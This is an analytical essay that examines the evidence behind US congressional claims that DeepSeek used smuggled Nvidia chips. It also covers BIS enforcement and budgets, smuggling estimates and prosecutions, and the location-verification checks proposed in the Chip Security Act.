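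The evidence is much better for some of these chips than for others. For the A100s, the committee could cite an August 2024 technical paper about Firefly, the computing cluster that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer. For the H800s, DeepSeek itself said that it trained V3 on 2,048 of them, and Tom's Hardware compared that figure with the SemiAnalysis estimate. SemiAnalysis is the only source for the remaining 8,000 or so. The H20 figure is also uncertain, because Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more", and it is unclear how many chips had arrived.

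SemiAnalysis was the committee's only cited source for the 10,000 H100s, the only chips in the estimate that Nvidia could never sell to China without a license. The smuggling allegation therefore depended on the least certain part of the count. Two months later, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither the official nor Nvidia published the evidence for their claims.

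Even if the H100 figure is right, DeepSeek may have had legal access to some of those chips. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips, not that it owned them, and that the chips were in several places. Until October 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could legally buy H100s for use abroad, and renting them abroad remained legal after that.

DeepSeek's funding provides a rough check on the total. The committee reported that the company started with $420 million, about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for the servers. High-Flyer could have paid the rest over several years, but that would have been a very large commitment for a hedge fund. Three of the four chip counts are exactly 10,000, which suggests that they are rough guesses and could each be off by several thousand.

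### The fourth finding of "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The last of the report's four findings was that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export". The table applies the chip rules to the committee's own list:

| Chip | Estimated number | Likely date of purchase | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a license then? | License required on 16 April 2025? |
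|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 10,000 | Late March to 23 October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 30,000 | 2024 and early 2025 | Yes | Yes, for one week |
| H100 | 10,000 | Unknown | No | Yes |

The finding is literally true, since all 60,000 chips needed a license on the day the report came out. But if the purchase dates are right, Nvidia could lawfully have sold 50,000 of them to a Chinese buyer at the time of purchase. That leaves at most 10,000 that DeepSeek could have obtained only by smuggling or through some arrangement abroad.

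The government told Nvidia about the new license requirement for the H20 on 9 April, and the news became public on 15 April. *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the later date for the ban. The Select Committee published its report on 16 April. If the finding counted the H20s, half of the chips it described as "currently restricted" had been restricted for a week.

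The report probably didn't count the H20s as restricted chips. It recommends that the government expand export controls to additional chips and gives the H20 as an example, which would make no sense if the committee had known that the H20 was already controlled. The House Select Committee on China also said in its press release that only "some" of DeepSeek's chips were subject to controls. Without the H20s there are still 30,000 restricted chips, so the finding of "tens of thousands" did not depend on the new H20 rule.

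The word "currently" is a problem mainly because of the A100s and H800s. The committee applied the law as it stood in 2025 to chips that DeepSeek or High-Flyer had probably bought years earlier, as Warren and Hawley had done in February.

The committee's leaders knew the difference between legal sales and smuggling. In their January letter to the national security adviser, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that the H20 was "currently outside the scope of U.S. export controls" and that Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside them too. They used both facts to argue for faster updates to the rules, which was a good argument with stronger evidence than there was for smuggling. The April report repeats part of this argument, but only in its body, where it criticizes Nvidia for making the best chips it could while "skirting" the controls.

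The press release was harsher than the report. Under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", it stated that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and that the company might have got them by evading the controls, so the heading presented a possibility as fact. The release also confused the chips DeepSeek had with the chips it used to build its models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 3 percent of 60,000, and used 512 chips for the main R1 runs. It surely used others for experiments and serving customers, but nobody had reported that it used the whole stock to develop a model.

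The press release also said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had ordered a modified chip to exploit loopholes "after October 2023 restrictions", but the report says he did so because of the 2022 controls. The press release may have confused the H20 with an earlier chip.

Outside readers drew the conclusion that the press release suggested. FDD wrote that the report accused DeepSeek of having "illicitly accessed" Nvidia's chips to train its most advanced models. Tech Policy Press summarized the chip finding as a claim about H100s, which make up a sixth of the chips the committee listed.

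Moolenaar himself later misdescribed the April report in a letter of 18 July 2025 opposing H20 sales, writing that it had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled the development" of R1 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The report listed 30,000 H20s among DeepSeek's likely chips and recommended controlling them, but it did not detail how they enabled R1's development.

The idea was reasonable, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers, which the H20 does well. But in the figures it published for R1 in September, DeepSeek reported using H800s for both of the main runs. Moolenaar could not have known that in July, although he could have checked what his own report said.

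### The evidence for smuggling

The report also claimed there was "growing evidence of a coordinated effort by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies" to import banned chips illegally. Its evidence of DeepSeek's involvement came mainly from a criminal case in Singapore. It said the authorities there had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek".

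The headlines cited in the report's footnotes are worded more cautiously. The Reuters headline cited for the charges refers to three people charged with fraud "that media link to Nvidia chips". A second Reuters headline, from 3 March, reports a Singaporean minister saying that the servers in the case "may contain" such chips. Prosecutors had charged the three with fraud, and the connection to DeepSeek came from the press. The case was a good reason to investigate, but it did not establish that DeepSeek had received any chips.

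The committee's other direct evidence was the Commerce Department's inquiry into whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips through Singapore. The report cited a 31 January news story about the inquiry, which had not reached a finding. The report also cited a Wall Street Journal article about Chinese buyers ordering Nvidia's newest chips, but it did not connect those buyers to DeepSeek.

The report's chart of Nvidia's revenue is even weaker evidence about DeepSeek. Singapore's share rose sharply after 2022 as China's fell, but the report acknowledges that shipments to Singapore brought in less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia said it records sales by billing address and that "the associated products are shipped to other locations", such as the United States and Taiwan, but not to China. *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, in Tom's Hardware,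 printed the statement in full. Nvidia's explanation accounts for the gap between revenue and shipments but does not rule out diversion, because it covers only where Nvidia sent the chips, not where a dishonest buyer might send them next.

In their January letter, however, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had named the American "embargo on high-end chips" as a major obstacle for his company. He would have had less reason to complain if DeepSeek could easily get around the embargo, though he might have said the same if its supply of smuggled H100s was too small or too expensive.

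### What the committee asked Nvidia for

On the day it published the report, the Select Committee wrote to Huang. According to Tom's Hardware, it demanded a list of every customer in China or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that had acquired more than 499 AI chips since the start of 2020. For each customer, Nvidia was to name the buyer and end user and give the types and quantities of chips, the dates and the stated destination. Claims Journal reported that the request covered 11 countries, which matches China plus ASEAN's ten members at the time.

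The committee also asked Nvidia for all of its communications with DeepSeek, and for its contracts with Chinese organizations under American restrictions. The deadline was 30 April, according to Mintz.

These were sensible requests. A list going back to 2020 could show whether High-Flyer had bought its A100s in 2021 and its H800s in 2023, which would answer most of Babin's question. It would be less useful for finding smuggled H100s. A smuggler could stay off the list by splitting an order among several companies that each bought fewer than 500 chips, or by buying through a company outside the region. Nvidia could report only the destination a buyer had declared, which a smuggler would falsify.

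Nvidia denied wrongdoing. In January, Reuters' *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips* quoted the company as saying that its products "comply with all requirements set by the government". In April, Nvidia added that the government tells American companies what they can sell and where, and "we follow the government's directions to the letter". Nvidia said that if the government objected to its exports, "it would instruct us", and the government had just done so for the H20.

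This was a fair defense of Nvidia's H800 and H20 sales, which the rules had allowed, but it did not answer the question about H100s, because Nvidia can obey every rule and still sell to a customer who passes the chips on.

### What Nvidia's documents showed

Moolenaar described some of the results nine months later, in a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published on 28 January 2026. He signed it alone. He wrote that the documents showed Nvidia staff had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" and helped it achieve "major training efficiency gains" on the H800. He wrote mainly to argue for strict enforcement of the new rule on H200 sales, which requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military purposes.

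He quoted two passages about training. One attributed the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other, which he called internal "boasting", stated that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

Both passages also appear, word for word, in the technical report that DeepSeek published with V3 in December 2024. The sentence about GPU-hours is in the abstract, and "co-design" is DeepSeek's description of its own work. Someone at Nvidia most likely copied or summarized the report. If so, the quotations show that Nvidia was following DeepSeek closely, but not that Nvidia's engineers produced the savings.

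Moolenaar may have had better evidence in documents he did not quote. He wrote that Nvidia's technology development staff had helped DeepSeek run its software efficiently, which would be normal support for a large customer. But he gave no example of a problem they had solved, so readers cannot tell whether Nvidia contributed something essential or answered routine questions. His wording supports either reading, since he calls the support "extensive" in some places and "standard" in another.

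The rest of what he quoted was less surprising. Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made package for business customers, and it publicly released one ten days after R1 came out. It had also used R1 to write software for its own chips, which anyone could do with an open-weight model. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, dates the documents' contents to 2024, but the material about R1 must be later because DeepSeek released the model in January 2025.

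The letter also confuses R1 with V3. It says the documents show how Nvidia helped DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", but both passages about training concern V3. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) followed the letter in attributing R1's performance to the co-design.

The letter weakens the case that DeepSeek built its models with smuggled chips. It repeats that the company "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing the April report, but everything it says about training concerns the H800. It doesn't mention H100s, purchases through Singapore or anything from the customer list the committee had demanded. Moolenaar was arguing that Chinese buyers cannot be trusted with the H200, so he had good reason to include evidence of smuggling if he had found any.

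Moolenaar also conceded that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary customer. He wrote that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" when Nvidia worked with it, and that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor. Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". This is hard to reconcile with the committee's position nine months earlier, when it described DeepSeek as a tool for "subverting" American export controls. Moolenaar tried to explain the difference by writing that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only later, but most of his evidence for this concerns the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models after their release, which has no bearing on how the company got its chips.

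The committee's complaint about Nvidia is somewhat stronger. If Nvidia's engineers helped a Chinese customer work around the H800's slow links, they made the chip's one remaining restriction less effective. The letter does not accuse them of breaking any law. The controls it describes applied to selling chips, and DeepSeek already had its H800s. Whether American engineers should be free to give such help is a serious policy question, and the committee could have raised it without calling DeepSeek's chips illicit.

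The part of Nvidia's reply that Reuters quoted did not address the point. Nvidia said China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology.

### The reports about Blackwell chips

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said the company was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, the generation of chips after Hopper. Unlike the H800 and H20, Blackwells had never been available to Chinese buyers without a license, so there was never a period when DeepSeek could have legally imported them without one.

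The six said buyers installed the chips in data centers in countries that could lawfully receive them, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that buyers dismantled the servers after companies that develop server equipment had inspected the sites. Nvidia called the story "far-fetched". In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, it said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners.

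With several thousand Blackwells, DeepSeek could train a model like V3 much faster than it did originally. The B200, a common Blackwell chip, can do a little over twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H800. If DeepSeek used 3,000 B200s as efficiently as it used its H800s, it could repeat V3's training run in about two and a half weeks, compared with the eight weeks it took on 2,048 H800s.

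Within two days, Moolenaar was treating the report as fact. In a letter to Lutnick dated 12 December (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he wrote that reports had "revealed" that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". His only source was Bloomberg's summary of The Information's article. The article relied on six people with knowledge of the matter, which is a respectable basis for a news story, but Bloomberg had not confirmed their account, so citing it added no further evidence.

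In February 2026, a second source, a senior Trump administration official, said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. In a longer version of the story carried by Deccan Herald, the official also said that the model had probably relied on distillation. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

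The official's statement makes the December report more believable, because the American government has ways of learning about a data center in Inner Mongolia that reporters lack, and the official presented the claim as fact rather than suspicion. But the statement supports only the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwells, not that they arrived by way of dismantled servers. The two accounts also may not be independent, since the official may have relied on some of the same people as The Information, or on the article itself.

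The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs that it had used American chips, and would say that it had trained the model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The prediction may well be right, but it makes the allegation harder to test, because a model with no trace of Blackwells would fit the official's account and training on Huawei's chips equally well.

Neither report has much bearing on R1. DeepSeek finished that model by January 2025, when Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwells in quantity, and DeepSeek's account of training it on H800s is still the best available. DeepSeek may have bought its chips legally in 2023 and turned to smugglers once it could no longer buy good ones legally. In that case, the Select Committee's charge of illicit procurement would be true of DeepSeek's later models but still unproven for R1, the model the committee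 was investigating.

The evidence about the chips behind DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4, is mixed. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues found that the company was doing very little with Huawei's chips despite announcing partnerships. A year later, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*, another Reuters story, published in The Standard. Chipmakers normally get a new model early so that they can make it run well on their hardware. This prepares the hardware for inference, so early access would be just as useful to Huawei if DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

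## Chip smuggling and its policing: the House Foreign Affairs hearing of June 2025

Whether or not DeepSeek used smuggled chips, other Chinese buyers were getting them in large numbers by mid-2025. On 12 June, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about how his agency policed the smuggling. Members knew that chips were leaking to China and that BIS was short of staff, but they showed little sense of the scale. Prosecutors have since alleged that one group moved $510 million of servers to China in the two months before the hearing.

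### What members asked Kessler

Bill Huizenga (R-MI) chaired the hearing, which was formally about BIS's budget. The official record is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). The exchanges below mostly follow Nimitz Tech's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), an unofficial newsletter summary. Because it paraphrases, it is a better guide to what members asked about than to how well they phrased their questions.

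Huizenga asked whether BIS had seen significant diversion of American AI chips and whether location tracking could help prevent it. Kessler confirmed that attempts at diversion were frequent and asked for more money for enforcement. The summary includes no answer about tracking.

In a typical diversion scheme, a front company in the United States or another country that can lawfully receive the chips orders servers and lies about who will use them. Workers then relabel the servers and ship them to China, often through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Chinese brokers can sell them openly, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The paperwork may look fine until the servers reach their declared destination, and after that BIS usually has to rely on the buyer to say where they are. Huizenga evidently understood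 this, and he had introduced a bill on chip tracking the month before the hearing.

Keith Self (R-TX) asked about a gap in the Entity List that let blacklisted companies buy through unlisted subsidiaries. He asked whether the government should treat a subsidiary as blacklisted if a listed company owned half of it. Kessler agreed the concern was legitimate. BIS adopted such a rule that September, then suspended it for a year in November as part of a trade truce with China.

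The gap mattered less for AI chips than for other goods, because BIS had required a license since October 2023 for chip sales to any company with a Chinese parent. An ownership test would also miss a front company in Malaysia with no Chinese owner on paper.

Self also complained that American companies slightly reduced their chips' capabilities to escape the controls. Kessler replied that companies will follow whatever limits are lawful, so BIS has to set limits that don't undermine national security. This fairly describes how Nvidia came to sell the H800 and H20, though those sales were legal and therefore not diversion.

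James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, asked Kessler about recent Chinese advances, including DeepSeek's progress and Huawei's operating system. Kessler answered this broad question in general terms, saying the advances showed the need for stronger controls on hardware and software. Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing includes no question about the Singapore fraud case, which the press had linked to DeepSeek, or about the Commerce Department's inquiry into DeepSeek's purchases.

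In his opening statement, Huizenga had quoted the company founder's complaint about "bans on shipments of advanced chips" as evidence that China's AI companies depend on American technology (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025). He also said that the Chinese Communist Party was working around the clock "to steal chips". The prosecutions described below mostly concern brokers and front companies working for money, although Chinese state bodies may have been among their customers.

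### Huawei's 200,000 chips

Huizenga also asked about Lutnick's recent statement that China could make 200,000 AI chips. According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Ami Bera (D-CA) called this a surprisingly small number. For comparison, Zafar cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers in 2024.

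Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Kessler warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. He was right to be cautious. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar cited Huawei's announcement that it would make 750,000 of a newer chip, although he estimated that this was less than a week of American production after adjusting for quality.

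Kessler's figure also drew attention away from a very large diversion that researchers had already uncovered. In October 2024 they found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend processors. According to the House Select Committee on China, a Chinese design company called Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these components as its own and passed them to Huawei. The Ascend 910C uses two of them, so Huawei had enough for almost 1.5 million chips, or more than seven years of output at Kessler's rate. (It also needed memory, which was scarce.)

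The hearing summary records no question about this case. Huizenga did ask Kessler to investigate the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and by February 2026 he was calling the TSMC affair the worst violation of export controls in American history.

### BIS's staff and budget

Bera brought up how many staff BIS had lost. Kessler acknowledged the reductions but said the agency could meet its current responsibilities. He later told Moylan that his staff was inadequate for the scale of the challenge. He may have meant that BIS could do what the law required but not much more. Bera had still found a weakness in the administration's case, since it was asking for new agents after losing experienced ones.

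The administration requested $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, including a 133 percent increase for enforcement. According to Axios, the budget would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States and raise the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30. Huizenga endorsed the request.

BIS was small for the job. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They also cited a report that BIS had only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. By their account, the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than double BIS's annual enforcement spending.

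Congress provided much less than the administration had asked for. In February 2026 Huizenga said that the House had supported a 77 percent increase but the Senate had agreed to only 23 percent (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). A 23 percent increase would bring the budget to about $235 million, based on the earlier figure of $191 million that Grunewald and Fist give.

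Kessler was blunter when he returned to the committee in July 2026, saying in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, about twice the number he gave in 2025, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. His account was close to what Bera had suggested a year earlier.

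Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But the large settlements Kessler listed involved Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, established companies that had sold chipmaking tools, design software or electronics. BIS can collect little from a front company set up to buy servers, so the case for more agents shouldn't depend on fines.

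### How many chips reached China

CNAS released the paper on 11 June, the day before the hearing (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, no member cites the estimate, although Fist had testified to the House Science subcommittee two months earlier.

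The method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which reused this part of the model, gives likely ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor in a year. Taking the middle of each range on a multiplicative scale gives a figure close to the median:

75 vendors × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second number, whose upper limit is almost 60 times its lower limit. Reporters had found some vendors selling a few dozen chips a month and others handling orders of more than 2,000, and nobody knows which kind is typical.

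Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but some sellers may have advertised the same chips or had none. Grunewald and Fist call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with their range, which starts at 10,000.

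They estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. So smuggling could have been anything from a minor source of China's new training capacity to one of the main ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, later cited the estimate of 140,000 chips without giving a range.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025 together. Many were newer and more powerful than the H100, so it put their combined computing power at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Epoch AI combined the vendor method with a second one, which starts from the chips named in indictments and press investigations and adjusts for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter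 of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics provide a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by a factor of six. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the largest American case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone.

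In May 2025, the month before the hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. Singapore had already brought charges over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips, so there was evidence, although no court had tested it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund later used Huang's remark against the company.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules.

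### The prosecutions

Most of the known cases are still allegations. The table gives the position in the latest report on each, with the number of chips from Epoch AI where it has one:

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Chips | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Fraud over servers worth $390 million, using a shell company as a false end user | About 15,600 | Nine arrests, three people charged (April 2026) |
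| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | At least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | About 1,600 | Two people charged (April 2026) |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa, November 2025 | Exports through Malaysia and Thailand by a property company that was a front | About 400 | Four people charged (April 2026) |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million | 1,776 | One guilty plea, two other people charged (April 2026) |
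| Super Micro, March 2026 | Diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion | About 80,000 | Three people under indictment (July 2026) |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | An attempt to order 750 servers worth $170 million | None known to have shipped | Three people charged (April 2026) |

The allegations Epoch AI has collected, some of them from the press, cover about 157,000 chips. The Gatekeeper shipments are the only ones it attributes to a plea deal, and they make up about 1 percent of the total. The guilty plea is good evidence that smuggling happened, but it covers too few chips to support an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

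Workers in the Gatekeeper case relabeled Nvidia's chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as "adapters". The group in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones had not been moved. Super Micro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, is one of the three people under indictment.

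The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of those servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. If so, Huizenga was asking about diversion just after one of the busiest periods of smuggling yet alleged, and Kessler's answer about frequent "attempts" greatly understated the problem. Kessler may have been unable to discuss an open investigation.

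Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, accounts for another 50,000 of the chips on Epoch AI's list. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not necessarily in China. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

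By 9 December 2026, a federal indictment had alleged that Megaspeed helped divert American technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company denied wrongdoing.

On this evidence, members in June 2025 understated the problem. They treated diversion as a serious risk that BIS needed more money to manage, when it was probably already supplying a substantial share of China's computing power. But they were too confident about who was responsible. In February 2026 Huizenga also treated a report about DeepSeek's use of smuggled chips as settled, and promised that his bill would ensure the company could "never again" get chips on the black market, which no tracking system can guarantee.

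### How a location check works

Huizenga's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to have some way of detecting whether advanced AI chips have been diverted. The strictest option measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A server at a known location, such as a data center in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

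Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent an average of at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way:

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every device along the route adds a delay. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds, so a reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds did not come from China.

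A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves little room for ordinary network delays.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't easily make it seem closer. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fiber, so a dedicated radio link could stretch the 1,000 kilometers to 1,500, which is still well short of Hainan. In a more serious attack, the smuggler would extract the chip's secret key and give it to a computer in Singapore that answers in the chip's place. If each chip has its own key, this requires skilled work on every chip, unless someone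 finds a flaw that affects them all.

The simplest way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, and the government knows that the chip has stopped responding but not where it is. It can still ask the buyer for an explanation before approving the next order. Grunewald and Fist recommended checks of this kind and thought they would show which exporters and later owners had let chips disappear.

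### The objections and the bill's progress

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". BISI, a British research institute, expected in *AI Chip Smuggling* that industry would resist because of the cost and complexity of building location checks into chips.

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster (D-IL), a cosponsor of the bill and a member of the Science Committee, said company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But in December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, software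 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to adopt the tracking software Fleet Intelligence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This requirement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, although it doesn't show that the software can withstand an owner's attempts to fool it.

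The security objection to location checks is that a new function inside a chip gives hackers something to attack. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against building backdoors or kill switches into its products for this reason. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that location checks require no backdoors, kill switches or hardware changes. The reply is sound for a well-designed check, because a chip that only signs a number doesn't have to accept commands from anyone. But Congress has left the design to the Commerce Department, and foreign customers may not trust an American agency to limit the checks to location.

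The committee's March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is weaker than much of the debate suggested. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as location checks. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspectors need to arrive unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

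The Super Micro indictment supports Rehman's point. If the defendants fooled inspectors with dummy servers, more inspections of the same kind might have failed too, but a dummy server could not have produced a missing chip's signature. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination country. The bill's requirement would apply only to advanced AI chips, and Commerce could accept inspections instead.

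CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies with digital records. This would make it harder to redirect a shipment, but it would not reveal what happens to a server after a lawful delivery.

Congress moved slowly until late 2026. In July, lawmakers began trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense policy bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott (R-SC), chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

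By then, members were also investigating Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of being a Chinese spy. He told senators he did not believe she was one. The Business Times credited the hearing with speeding up the bills. As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the defense bill, and Congress expected to pass that bill within days.

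### Renting chips abroad

Even a perfect tracking system would not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in another country. A developer in Beijing can send its data and software to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, while the chips stay outside China. According to Epoch AI, such rental is generally legal as long as the provider screens its customers against sanctions lists and respects rules on certain end uses. Epoch AI does not count it in its smuggling estimates.

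These deals can be large. The Select Committee's April 2026 report cites press accounts that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using the provider Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. By Epoch AI's measure, those chips have as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s, more than 40 times that of the chips the Gatekeeper plea deal covers. Alibaba was also reportedly training its latest models in Southeast Asia.

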